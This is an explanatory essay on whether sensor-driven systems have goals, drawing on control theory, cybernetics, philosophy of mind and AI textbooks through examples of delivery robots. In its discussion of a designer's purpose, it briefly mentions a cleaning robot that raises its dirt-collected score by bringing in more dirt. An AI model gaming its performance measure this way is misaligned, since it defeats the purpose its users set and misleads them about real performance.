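# Do systems that act on sensor readings have goals? Control, goal representation and wanting

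## Sensors, control rules and goals: three robots on one route

Philosophers, psychologists, biologists and engineers call a system goal-directed if its behaviour tends toward some condition or if it acts in order to bring one about. A system can do one without the other. A thermostat switches a heater on and off, and the room stays near 20 °C. A line-following robot steers along a strip of paint, an ant walks back to its nest after foraging, and a person drives to work. All four act on what they sense, and in ordinary speech all four have goals. But ordinary speech does not separate three questions: whether the system has a goal at all, whether something inside it represents that goal, and whether it wants to achieve it. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

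Each of these systems has a controller, which turns sensor readings and any stored states into actions. The controller follows a rule called its policy, which assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each input. A simple invented case shows how systems with very different policies can behave alike for a long time.

Three delivery robots travel the same 5 km road to the same depot every morning. The line follower has a sensor that measures how far it has drifted from a painted line, and it stops where the line ends. The turn-list robot has a camera and a stored list of landmarks with what to do at each: petrol station, left; church, right; red gate, stop. The map robot stores a map of junctions, the length of each road between them, and its destination, junction 14. Before it sets off, it searches the map for the shortest path. *Goal-based agents*, a page of course material from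 Oxford Lifelong Learning, shows how a program can search for a route. It treats driving from junction *a* to junction *b* as a single move, which is possible only if the vehicle is at *a* and a street connects the two, and which leaves the vehicle at *b*. The program chains moves together until one chain reaches the destination.

### The line follower's loop

The line follower is the simplest of the three, and nearly everything it does is basic arithmetic. e-Yantra, a robotics teaching project, describes a version whose controller uses only one reading, the robot's sideways offset from the line, *y*. The controller subtracts the offset from zero to get the error, *e* = 0 − *y*, and multiplies the error by a fixed number, the gain, to get a steering command. The robot therefore steers harder the farther it is from the line and doesn't steer when it is on the line.

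If each step of the loop corrects half the offset, a robot that starts 8 cm to the right of the line is 4 cm off after one step, then 2, then 1. If each step instead corrects 2.5 times the offset, the first correction is 20 cm to the left, which puts the robot 12 cm to the left of the line. The next correction is 30 cm to the right, and the offsets keep growing: 8, −12, 18, −27. In general, a step that corrects *g* times the offset, where *g* is called the gain, multiplies the offset by 1 − *g*, so the offset shrinks only when *g* is between 0 and 2. Real robots don't follow this rule exactly, because the steering command changes the heading and only then the offset, but their builders face a similar trade-off. According to Learning LEGO MINDSTORMS EV3's *Proportional line follower*, a robot with too large a gain wiggles back and forth, and one with too small a gain has trouble with tight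 curves.

Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback, in which a measured deviation produces an action that reduces it. A correction of 2.5 times the offset still points toward the line, but it is too big to reduce the offset. Zero offset is the loop's reference value, the value at which a feedback controller holds a sensed quantity, as a thermostat holds a room at its set temperature. The controller may hold it imperfectly. If the road's slope pulls the robot 1 cm to the right at every step, the robot that corrects half its offset settles 2 cm from the line, where its 1 cm correction cancels the pull, even though its reference value is still zero.

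This loop contains the robot's offset from the line, a target offset of zero and a gain, but nothing that represents the depot. The robot reaches the depot every morning because somebody painted the line to lead there.

### Three changes to the road

On an ordinary morning, someone watching only the robots' movements from the roadside could not tell them apart. Their policies differ on inputs that don't occur then, so finding the difference requires changing the conditions. One test is to repaint the line so that it leads to a quarry. A second is to close the short road with a barrier while a 7 km road to the depot stays open. A third is to move the depot across town and leave the line, the landmarks and the roads as they were.

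| Situation | Line follower | Turn-list robot | Map robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | Reaches the depot | Reaches the depot | Reaches the depot |
| Line repainted | Ends at the quarry | Reaches the depot | Reaches the depot |
| Short road blocked | Stops at the barrier | Stops at the barrier | Searches again and takes the 7 km road |
| Depot moved | Ends at the old site | Ends at the old site | Ends at the old site |
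| Repair after the move | New paint | New list of landmarks and turns | One new destination entry |

The map robot can take the detour only if it can detect the barrier and delete the closed road from its map. Otherwise it stops at the barrier like the other two. If the depot moves, none of the three robots reaches it. The map robot's destination entry is still "junction 14", so it drives there and arrives at an empty yard. Fixing this takes a smaller change in the map robot than in the others.

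The detour also doesn't prove that the robot has a map inside it. A longer turn list could include a pair for the barrier (turn back, take the second left), and someone who watched only that detour couldn't tell the list from a search. The list is limited by its size. With 20 roads, each open or closed, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible patterns of closure, and the list needs suitable entries for every pattern that calls for a different route. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe the extreme case, a table that assigns an action to every possible history of sensor readings. Such a table would produce whatever behaviour its designer chose, but for chess alone it would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries.

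### Reflex agents and goal-based agents

Russell and Norvig define an agent in their textbook as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. This definition is loose enough to include all three robots and, by their own account, a clock. They sort agents by how the program picks an action. A simple reflex agent applies a condition–action rule to its current reading and ignores everything earlier. Their example is an automated taxi that brakes when the brake lights of the car in front come on. The line follower is a simple reflex agent, and so is the turn-list robot, as long as each landmark calls for only one action. If the route passes the same church twice, with a right turn the first time and a left turn the second, the robot also has to keep count, which makes it a reflex agent with internal state.

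A goal-based agent also has information that describes desirable situations, and it combines this with information about what its actions lead to. At a junction the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the correct choice depends on where the passenger is going. The designer of a reflex taxi works out the correct action beforehand and builds in only the answer, whereas a goal-based taxi works out the action itself. This takes more computation per decision but makes the taxi easier to adapt when circumstances change. If it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi updates its knowledge of how well its brakes work, and every behaviour that depends on the brakes changes accordingly. In the reflex taxi, somebody has to rewrite a large number of rules. Similarly, a new destination requires changing only the goal in the goal-based taxi, but the reflex taxi needs a whole new set of turning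 rules.

Russell and Norvig also give an animal example of precomputed behaviour. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If someone removes the ball on the way, they report, the beetle continues to the nest and goes through the motions of plugging it. In their view, evolution has built in the assumption that the beetle still has the ball, much as a designer might, and the beetle does not notice when that assumption fails.

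The line between the two designs is less clear than their names suggest. The chapter *Intelligent Agents*, in a later edition of the textbook, counts a taxi's destination as part of its internal state, because the taxi could be in the same place at the same time but heading somewhere else. Yet this example comes from the discussion of reflex agents. The taxi is driving home and has a rule to fill up on the way unless the tank is at least half full. So a stored state can steer an agent that does no search. One could fit the turn-list robot with a switch marked "depot" and "harbour" that selects one of two lists. From outside, flicking the switch would look just like changing the map robot's destination entry. However, the switch works only for places to which somebody has already written out the turns, while the map robot can take any junction on its map as its destination.

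Researchers on animal navigation make similar distinctions. The review *Biologically based artificial navigation systems* ranks strategies by the complexity of the processing they require. From simplest to most complex, they are guidance, place recognition-triggered response, topological navigation and metric navigation. The line follower roughly matches guidance, and the turn-list robot matches place recognition-triggered response. The map robot's navigation is topological if its map holds mainly the connections between places, and metric if the map holds enough geometry to plot a course across open ground.

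### Five things that "goal" can mean

People might say the line follower's goal is to deliver parcels, to get to the depot, to reach the end of the line, or to keep the offset at zero. Each is a reasonable answer to a different question. *When we speak about entities 'wanting' things, or having 'goal-directed behaviour'*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, attributes part of the confusion to how expertise is divided. People who study one class of system closely mostly talk to each other, so they seldom need separate words for the different senses of "goal". The table of robots distinguishes five of these senses.

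The **designer's purpose** is what the maker or user wants a device for, whether or not anything in the device corresponds to it. All three robots have the same purpose, and repainting the line doesn't change it. The line follower at the quarry is still meant to deliver to the depot, so the company calls the trip a failure. Russell and Norvig use "goals" in this sense when they list purity, yield and safety as the goals of a refinery controller. A footnote adds that the agent need not represent such goals, since they only describe the measure by which someone will judge the design. The corresponding column in *Intelligent Agents* is headed "performance measure", which is a clearer label. A measure can also differ from the purpose behind it. If a cleaning robot is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up, a clever robot can raise its score by bringing in more dirt to pick up.

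An **end state** is the condition that a system's behaviour tends to reach or keep, as seen from outside. Every ordinary morning, the line follower finishes at the depot, which is also the end of the line. Only the repainting shows that its end state is being at the end of the line, rather than at the depot. Nothing inside a system has to correspond to its end state. Oxford Lifelong Learning makes this point about a robot vacuum cleaner, which leaves the room clean although its program contains no concept of a goal. The cyberneticists of the 1940s nonetheless tried to define purpose by outward behaviour of this kind.

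The **reference value** of the line follower is zero offset. The other robots also have reference values if they use feedback to keep their lane and hold their speed between junctions, but none of those values concerns the depot. Having a reference value does not guarantee that a robot will reach it. The robot on the sloping road settles 2 cm away from its reference value, and the one that corrects 2.5 times its offset has the same reference value but never settles. Philosophers disagree about whether a reference value already represents something.

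A **represented goal** is an internal state that stands for a condition to be brought about and guides action because it stands for that condition. The map robot's destination entry is the clearest candidate in the example. Without it, the robot's search has no target, and the robot does not make even the first turn. The last pair in the turn list, "red gate, stop", is a weaker candidate. It concerns the depot's own gate, but it affects the robot following the list only once that gate is in view. If the pair were removed, that robot would make every earlier turn as before and then drive past the depot.

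**Desire**, or wanting, is a motivating state that has content and combines with beliefs to select actions. Theories differ on what else it requires. The map robot comes close to meeting this minimal definition, because its destination entry and map together select its turns. But a taxi's satnav also holds an address and works out a route to it, and few people would say that the satnav wants to get there, although the passenger does.

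A person driving to work can, within ten minutes, do what all three robots do. She keeps to her lane by watching the markings, turns at the familiar church while thinking about something else, and works out another route when she finds a road closed. What guides her may therefore change during the trip.

Each of the five senses calls for different evidence. To learn a designer's purpose, one can ask the makers or read their specification, because the machine alone may not reveal it. Behaviour can reveal an end state if someone changes the surroundings enough to distinguish between descriptions that usually fit equally well. To find a reference value, one can disturb the sensed quantity slightly and measure where the system returns it, allowing for errors like the one on the sloping road, or read the value from the mechanism where possible. Mathematical results can also show what a controller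 must contain to do its job well.

Represented goals are harder to establish, because a long enough list of rules can produce the same behavior as a search. Experiments that change what an outcome is worth to an animal, or that block its usual path, give indirect evidence. Researchers can also look for the state that represents the goal by recording brain activity or inspecting trained networks, and then intervene on that state to test what it does. If changing "junction 14" in the robot's memory to "junction 9" changes its route, the entry guides the robot, whereas reading the entry shows only that it is there. Experiments on desire need a conceptual argument about what wanting requires, because the same finding can satisfy one theory of desire but not another.

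## Conceptual arguments: defining a goal by how a system behaves

An observer can watch how a system moves without examining its insides, so a definition of goals based on movement could cover machines, animals and people. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the best-known attempt at such a definition to a wartime project in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. The device had to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. It was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and an intended one. He and Bigelow then wrote an essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth that applied this analysis to torpedoes, cats and people.

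### From behaviour to teleology

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) look only at an object's input and output and set aside whatever is inside it. They define behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings, then narrow this category in four steps.

The first step separates active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it steers using energy that stays in the air.

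Next they divide active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully. But a machine can be designed for a purpose without behaving purposefully. A clock's hands move in an orderly way, but not towards any particular final position. Someone can just as well fire a gun at random, and hitting a target is not part of how it works.

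Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they defend the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass doesn't choose which muscles to contract. This example is odd support for a method that ignores what happens inside a system, because it relies on a person's awareness of her own decisions.

The third step is to ask whether negative feedback controls the behaviour while it is happening. The torpedo corrects its course all the way to the ship. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any new signal from the eye to reach the muscles in time, so the strike is purposeful but runs without feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by the remaining error. They argue that teleology had a bad name because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier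 one, which a feedback loop does not require. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, explains this with a toilet tank. After a flush, the float drops and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve shuts. The water ends up at the mark without its future level acting on anything.

The last step concerns prediction. A cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because the strength of a smell indicates distance but not time. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Like the bloodhound, the line follower is active, purposeful and controlled by feedback, but it cannot predict.

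### Taylor's objections and the car that follows a man

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the key terms in the 1943 essay were far too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) points out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object behaves whenever the things around it move. A milestone would then behave each time a lorry passed it. The essay's definition of a goal also depends on the word "correlation", which the essay uses once and never defines. In its ordinary sense, the word covers any mutual relation, so a stone that rolls into a ditch ends in a definite correlation with the ditch. Taylor also thought it was hard to identify the goal of a lifeless process without implicitly relying on human purposes.

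The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried Taylor's comments, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remark with some irritation that Taylor seems to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. They also describe a case, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, in which a car follows a man along a road, plainly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person is driving or sensors and mechanical controls are.

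In an analysis of behaviour, the answer has to be "none", as long as the two cars would respond alike to everything the man might do. If he climbs a wall and only the human driver gets out to chase him on foot, the behaviour differs, and the analysis may differ too. The example helps less with Taylor's worry about where the purpose comes from, because it states the purpose at the outset. A driver who only meant to frighten the man and planned to brake at the last moment would steer the same way until then.

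In his rejoinder, Taylor explained purpose in terms of belief and desire, both understood broadly. On this account, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also noted that a person doesn't have to watch her own behaviour to find out what she is trying to do. That seems right, but it gives an observer no way to tell whether a torpedo has a goal.

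### Nagel's three conditions

Later philosophers tried to replace "may be interpreted" with conditions that an observer could check. Ernest Nagel's version, which builds on work by Gerd Sommerhoff, is the one usually cited. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives its two central conditions as follows.

- **Plasticity:** the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
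- **Persistence:** when a disturbance within a certain range occurs, the system makes changes that compensate for it and so stays on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would otherwise have prevented the outcome.

Neither condition mentions goals or purposes, so the definition isn't circular. A falcon meets both with respect to catching prey, since it can start from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight when the prey moves. Nagel's own example is the human body, which meets both with respect to the water content of the blood, which he puts at 90%. The line follower is plastic and persistent with respect to zero offset, because it can start on either side of the line and recovers from small shoves.

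On this view, a system's goal depends on how the system works now, not on its history or its maker's intentions. A device that came together by accident could therefore be goal-directed. As Tugby notes, Rosenblueth and Wiener observed in 1950 that a weapon might home in on innocent people even though its designer didn't intend it to.

Nagel's third condition, orthogonality, is meant to exclude systems like a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back after any small push, so it looks both plastic and persistent. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls the condition "somewhat obscure", but it roughly requires that the quantity that drifts and the quantity that compensates be able to vary independently. A room can be cold while its heater is off, for example if someone cuts a wire, because only the thermostat makes the heater depend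 on the temperature. The marble fails the condition because its position on the slope already fixes the force that pulls it back.

### Powers's test

Nagel's conditions don't include a procedure for testing an unfamiliar system. The control theorist William Powers proposed one, the test for the controlled variable. Powers (1978) placed himself between B. F. Skinner, who attributed the apparent spontaneity of behaviour to forces acting on a mechanism, and Abraham Maslow, who attributed higher motives to people whose basic needs are met. In the test, the experimenter guesses which quantity the system controls and calculates how far a given disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the disturbance. She then applies the disturbance and measures how far the quantity moves. If it moves much less than predicted, she checks that the system's own action cancelled the disturbance, and that the cancelling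 stops when she prevents the system from sensing the quantity.

The sloping road pushes the line follower 1 cm sideways per step, so without steering it would be 20 cm off the line after 20 steps. With a gain of 0.5, the robot stays within 2 cm of the line, but if someone covers its sensor, it drifts as if it had no steering, so it controls its offset. In general, if the push is *d* per step and the gain is *g*, a robot that starts on the line has an offset of (*d*/*g*)(1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ) after *n* steps, compared with *nd* without steering. With a gain of only 0.05, the offset after 20 steps is about 12.8 cm instead of 20 cm. Control is a matter of degree, so the experimenter has to choose a cut-off for what counts.

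A single disturbance may not be enough to identify which quantity a system controls. If the painted line runs parallel to the kerb, a robot that returns to the line after a shove also returns to its old distance from the kerb. The table compares three disturbances, assuming the robot uses the brightness of the road under it to estimate its offset from the line.

| Disturbance | Offset from the line | Distance from the kerb | Sensor reading |
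|---|---|---|---|
| Shove the robot sideways | Returns to zero | Returns to its old value | Returns to zero |
| Repaint the line 30 cm nearer the kerb | Returns to zero | Ends 30 cm shorter | Returns to zero |
| Cast a shadow that shifts the reading by 3 cm | Ends at 3 cm | Changes by up to 3 cm | Returns to zero |

Only the sensor reading survives all three. This agrees with Powers's general theory, in which organisms control what they perceive, and affect the outside world only to the extent that their perceptions track it. He illustrated this for computer hobbyists in the magazine Byte (1979) with a man called Chip, who drives along a straight road in a gusty wind that changes every few minutes. Chip has to steer differently with each gust to keep the car on course. Someone recording his hand movements would find little pattern in them unless she also recorded the wind.

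### The marble and the soaring bird

In their 1943 essay, Rosenblueth and colleagues allow only active behaviour to be purposeful, which is one way to exclude the marble. The marble's rolling is passive, because the energy comes from whoever lifted it up the side. But this rule also counts a bird's soaring as passive, which excludes too much, since a gull soaring home to its nest is as clear a case of purposeful behaviour as any.

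Orthogonality does better, though the result depends on what one holds fixed. Someone could argue that the marble also meets this condition, because turning the bowl upside down separates the marble's position from the force toward the centre, just as cutting the wire separates temperature from heating. The condition rules out the marble and keeps the thermostat only if the bowl's shape counts as part of the fixed physics and the thermostat's wiring does not.

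Powers's test gives a better reason. If someone presses steadily on the marble with a finger, it comes to rest where the slope balances the push, as anyone would predict from gravity and the shape of the bowl. The marble has no sensor and shows no unexplained resistance. The robot's measured offset differs by 18 cm from the drift that the road should cause, and this gap closes when the experimenter covers the sensor. But this reply no longer rests on outward movement alone, since the experimenter needs to know what the system senses and which forces it produces itself.

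### Empty mouseholes and dry streams

Much goal-directed behaviour fails, which is a problem for any definition based on the outcomes a system reaches. The 1943 essay describes a machine that steers toward a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard, and swings more and more widely until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes harder as a glass nears his mouth until the water spills. The line follower that corrects 2.5 times its offset has the same fault. It fails Powers's test because the disturbance grows instead of shrinking, but its reference value is still zero.

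The robot's behaviour is enough to answer that case. If an observer plots each steering correction against the preceding offset, the points lie on a straight line through zero. The observer can then tell where the robot would stop correcting, even though it never stays there.

The 1943 definition is harder to apply when the goal object doesn't exist, because it requires signals from the goal at some stage. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. Okasha mentions a salmon swimming to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up.

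Tugby shows that repairing the definition by asking what the cat would do if there were a mouse runs into the same trouble as defining dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble, by what would happen under test. On the repaired definition, the cat is after a mouse if it would persistently pursue and catch one that appeared. C. B. Martin's example is a live electric wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Likewise, the cat's owner might be standing by with salmon, ready to offer it the moment a mouse appears. The cat would then ignore the mouse, though it was waiting for one until that moment.

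One can add that the cat must keep the relevant psychological and physical properties throughout the hunt. That rules out the owner with the salmon, but not interference that leaves the animal unchanged. Tugby imagines a bird of prey that keeps missing its quarry because, in the place where it hunts, the quarry casts strange shadows that disorient it. One could also add that nothing gets in the way, but that requires defining an obstacle. No one can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't.

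Tugby therefore suggests using goal-directedness to explain the facts about what a system would do, rather than the other way round. Many philosophers now treat dispositions as real properties, which some of them call powers, and treat facts about what would happen as symptoms of them. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Goal-directedness could be a power of this kind, which a complex system can exercise from many starting points and despite obstacles. On this view, the cat at the empty mousehole has the power but doesn't get to exercise it.

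This seems the best reply available to the problem of the missing mouse, but it gives up the original aim of explaining goals without appealing to anything goal-like. Tugby accepts this and raises two further difficulties. First, if a power needs only a little plasticity and persistence to count as goal-directed, then most powers, perhaps all, are goal-directed. Second, it is unclear whether there can be a power to do the impossible, although people do seem to pursue impossible goals. Even on this account, an observer at the mousehole still has to find out which power the cat has.

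### Mouse, bird or cream

Scheffler's cat raises that second problem too. Its crouch is compatible with waiting for a mouse or a bird, and the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if someone set one down. We therefore can't identify its current goal by what it would pursue if offered, because that includes too much. In another case that Tugby collects, a bird of prey regularly wounds its victims instead of killing them. The bird is by hypothesis trying to kill, but its record suggests that its goal is to wound.

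A follower of Powers can answer part of this. Instead of offering the cat other things, the experimenter can change the scene and see what the crouch depends on. Suppose she blocks the hole and a new one opens a metre to the left. If the cat moves there, and cream on the far side of the room would not have affected where it crouched, then the crouch has to do with the hole. Changing the means similarly shows which description of Chip's action continues to hold. Byte describes him as writing a program and as writing a subroutine within it, both accurately. If Chip buys a dictation device and speaks the letters aloud, his finger movements stop but he still writes the subroutine.

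But such experiments can only rule out candidate goals. They may rule out cream as a cat's goal without distinguishing "catch a mouse" from "catch whatever small thing comes out of that hole". The experimenter could test those two by sending out something small that isn't a mouse, but there would then be a finer distinction to test. Okasha concludes that behaviour heavily underdetermines the goal and that it is better to appeal directly to internal factors. The problem may be as bad as he thinks for a cat, but it is less severe for a reference value, because a sensor responds to a limited range of things and an experimenter can vary them one at a time.

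### The plankton's light

Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton raises a different doubt, about whether such experiments find the quantity that matters. The plankton move up and down in the water over the course of the day. Okasha reports Wright's argument that experiments with artificial light can show that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha disagrees about the biology. Light is the main cue, but natural selection more likely favoured the movement for a benefit that varies with light level, such as avoiding predators.

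Which quantity a system regulates is a different fact from what regulating it is good for. The behavioural definition identifies the first, so it gives the wrong answer here if "goal" ought to mean the second. Shining a lamp into a tank can show which quantity the animals regulate, but finding out why regulating it helped their ancestors requires studying predators and survival. Similarly, the line follower regulates its offset, while the company values the deliveries.

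Wright also allowed that a function might be a later consequence of reaching the goal. Okasha points out that when the behaviour produces the goal and the goal produces the benefit, reaching the goal must be beneficial too, so one can call either the goal or the benefit the function. The goal and the function are clearly distinct only when the goal accompanies the benefit without producing it, as with light and predators.

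### A float, a set speed and a driver who gives up

With these repairs, a definition by behaviour can identify end states and reference values, in animals as well as in machines, but it reveals much less about what is inside a system. The water level in a toilet tank depends on how far the float sits from the valve, and can be changed by sliding the float along its link. With a car's cruise control, the driver instead presses a button at 65 miles per hour and that speed, as *The Things We Do* puts it, "somehow becomes the system's goal or purpose". Both devices pass Powers's test. If either contains a representation of a goal, it is more likely to be the cruise control, because it has to retain the chosen speed in some form, but nobody could learn that from how well it holds its speed on a hill.

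Okasha thinks that an inner state of this sort, which represents the endpoint and helps bring it about, is the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common. If they do not share it, he suspects that people project goals onto nature. Tugby doubts that simple systems can literally contain such representations.

Wanting fits the definition even less well. Okasha points out that people often drop a goal after pursuing it briefly, or switch to another when the first attempt fails. A driver who turns back at the first closed road may have wanted very much to get to work, even though her behaviour is less persistent than a toilet tank's. Hans Jonas, who criticised cybernetics for leaving out the needs of living things, thought we should not look for wanting in feedback at all.

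## Conceptual arguments: attributing goals in order to predict

If a woman's usual road to work floods, a colleague can guess that she will look for another one, and may even guess which, without knowing anything about her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on predictions of this kind. He held that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can reliably predict by assuming them, so there is no further question of whether a goal is really there inside. Dennett's theory, like Nagel's conditions, relies on a pattern in what a system does, but it also involves an observer who uses the pattern.

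### The intentional stance

Dennett called his method the intentional stance. The observer decides to treat the object as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. She then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. The map robot at the barrier, for example, ought to believe that the short road is closed, because its camera has just registered the barrier, and it ought to want to reach junction 14. The observer therefore predicts that it will take the 7 km road, and it does. She can predict this without knowing how the robot searches its map.

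Dennett distinguished this stance from two lower ones. In the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its composition and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its maker or natural selection shaped it to work. Each higher stance takes less work but adds a way for the prediction to be wrong. For example, someone who thinks of a mercury thermometer only as a thermometer will expect it to give a reading at 500 °C. They would need physics to predict that it will have melted and boiled by then.

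An observer with enough computing power could predict everything from physics alone. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined a Martian who does this, competing with a human. Both hear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour. She asks him to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the motion of every particle, and the human's success looks like magic to it. Dennett concluded that the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs and desires are objective, and that someone who knew all the physics could still miss them.

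The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that people often have irrational or bizarre beliefs, which an observer can't predict by assuming they are rational. The usual answer is that we recognise such beliefs only in people whose other beliefs are mostly sensible. Another objection involves a robot double of a man called Jones that acts exactly as he does but has a control chip and no thoughts. Anyone who takes the stance must attribute the same desires to Jones and the double, which critics find plainly false. Dennett denied that such a double is possible. His denial is somewhat plausible for a whole human life, because nobody could write one out as a list of responses. It is much less plausible for a delivery round, where the turn-list robot can match the map robot for months.

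### The thermostat dispute

The thermostat is the limiting case. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, credited it with only three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and with the goal that the room should be all right. He thought such attributions legitimate when they express the same information about a machine as they would about a person, and useful when they help someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

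He agreed that nobody needs to attribute beliefs to thermostats to understand them, but he included them in his theory of belief because that made the theory simpler. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a set with one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be awkward. He thought a theory of belief that left out the trivial cases would be awkward too.

John Searle used the thermostat to argue against the whole approach. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. Beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational, and Searle saw no way for a piece of metal on the wall to have such states. He later described the goals of such devices as "as-if" goals. He argued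 that we can also say water tries to get downhill by the easiest path, but if such descriptions were literally true, everything would have a mind.

Dennett accepted that the case for saying that a thermostat has beliefs is weak. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other sensors and switches. Nothing about it is specific to temperature. But suppose that engineers give it several ways to detect cold, then a camera that detects people shivering, then the ability to order fuel. With each addition, it could do fewer other jobs unchanged, and its inner states become more firmly tied to the warmth of a house. Dennett saw no point in this series at which as-if representation becomes real.

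That argument supports less than it may seem to, because a gradual series can have very different ends. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line, but notes that there can still be clear cases on either side of the borderline ones. He also points out that no experiment could distinguish a system with real desires from one that behaved in every respect as if it had them. Experiments on animals therefore can't settle whether the distinction exists.

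Applied to the thermostat, Dennett's own standard leads to a conclusion close to Searle's. The description "it turns the heater on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C" predicts everything that "it wants the room to be all right" predicts, and more exactly. Talk of wanting adds only misleading possibilities, such as that the thermostat could lose motivation.

### The robot that shoots at blue

Attributing a goal can also lead to false predictions. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round, and averages the pixels' colour values. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at that part of the scene and moves on. Anyone watching would conclude that its purpose is to eliminate blue objects.

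Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. A machine that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector, but the robot ignores it and fires through the hologram every time it enters the room. Someone then fits a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting at yellow things. Alexander also imagines adding a side module with human-level intelligence but no control over the laser. The module could learn exactly how holograms work, and the robot would still fire at them.

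One could still attribute a goal to the robot by adding exceptions, for example by saying that it minimises whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. In his view, the robot simply carries out its program and doesn't minimise anything. If the US Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, then attacking them was the goal of the department, as the robot's designer.

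Alexander is right about this robot, but the hologram and the lens don't prove it. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai describes a second robot that behaves identically. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, assigns negative value to blue cells, and always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot. It fires at holograms too, because its model of the world is bad. This robot does choose its actions by their expected effect on the amount of blue, though only in its own grid. We know that Alexander's robot is different because he describes its program, and we couldn't have distinguished the two robots by their behaviour.

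### Any behaviour maximises something

Adding enough exceptions to a goal can make it fit any behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who defines having a goal as maximising a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history of events, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Economists and AI researchers often describe rational agents as maximising expected utility.

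Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that every possible behaviour fits this description. For any system that always responds in the same way to the same inputs, one can define a utility function that gives a history the value 1 if every action in it is the one the system would take, and 0 otherwise. The system then achieves an expected utility of 1, the maximum possible. This construction works for the line follower, for Alexander's robot, and even for a robot that only twitches, because its utility function gives 1 to histories full of twitching. So saying that a system maximises some utility function rules out no behaviour, and one can write the function down only after finding out how the system behaves.

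On Dennett's approach, attributing a goal to a system is justified only if it predicts the system's behaviour better than a simpler description does. Several researchers gave Shah this reply. The physicist Max Tegmark similarly defines goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour that is easier to explain by its effects than by its causes.

Suppose a robot passes 100 different forks and takes the branch toward the depot at each. A list of its turns needs one bit per fork, or 100 bits. For someone who already has a road map, the description "it goes toward the depot" might need 30 bits. This goal description is longer than the list after 10 forks but shorter after 100. It also predicts the turn at the next fork, which isn't on the list. The utility function in Shah's construction saves no bits, because it has to contain the whole list.

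The line follower does worse by this standard. "It corrects half its offset at each step" is about as short as "it wants to be on the line" and predicts more, including how quickly the robot gets back. Attributing a goal adds nothing for someone who knows the rule, though it may still help an observer who doesn't.

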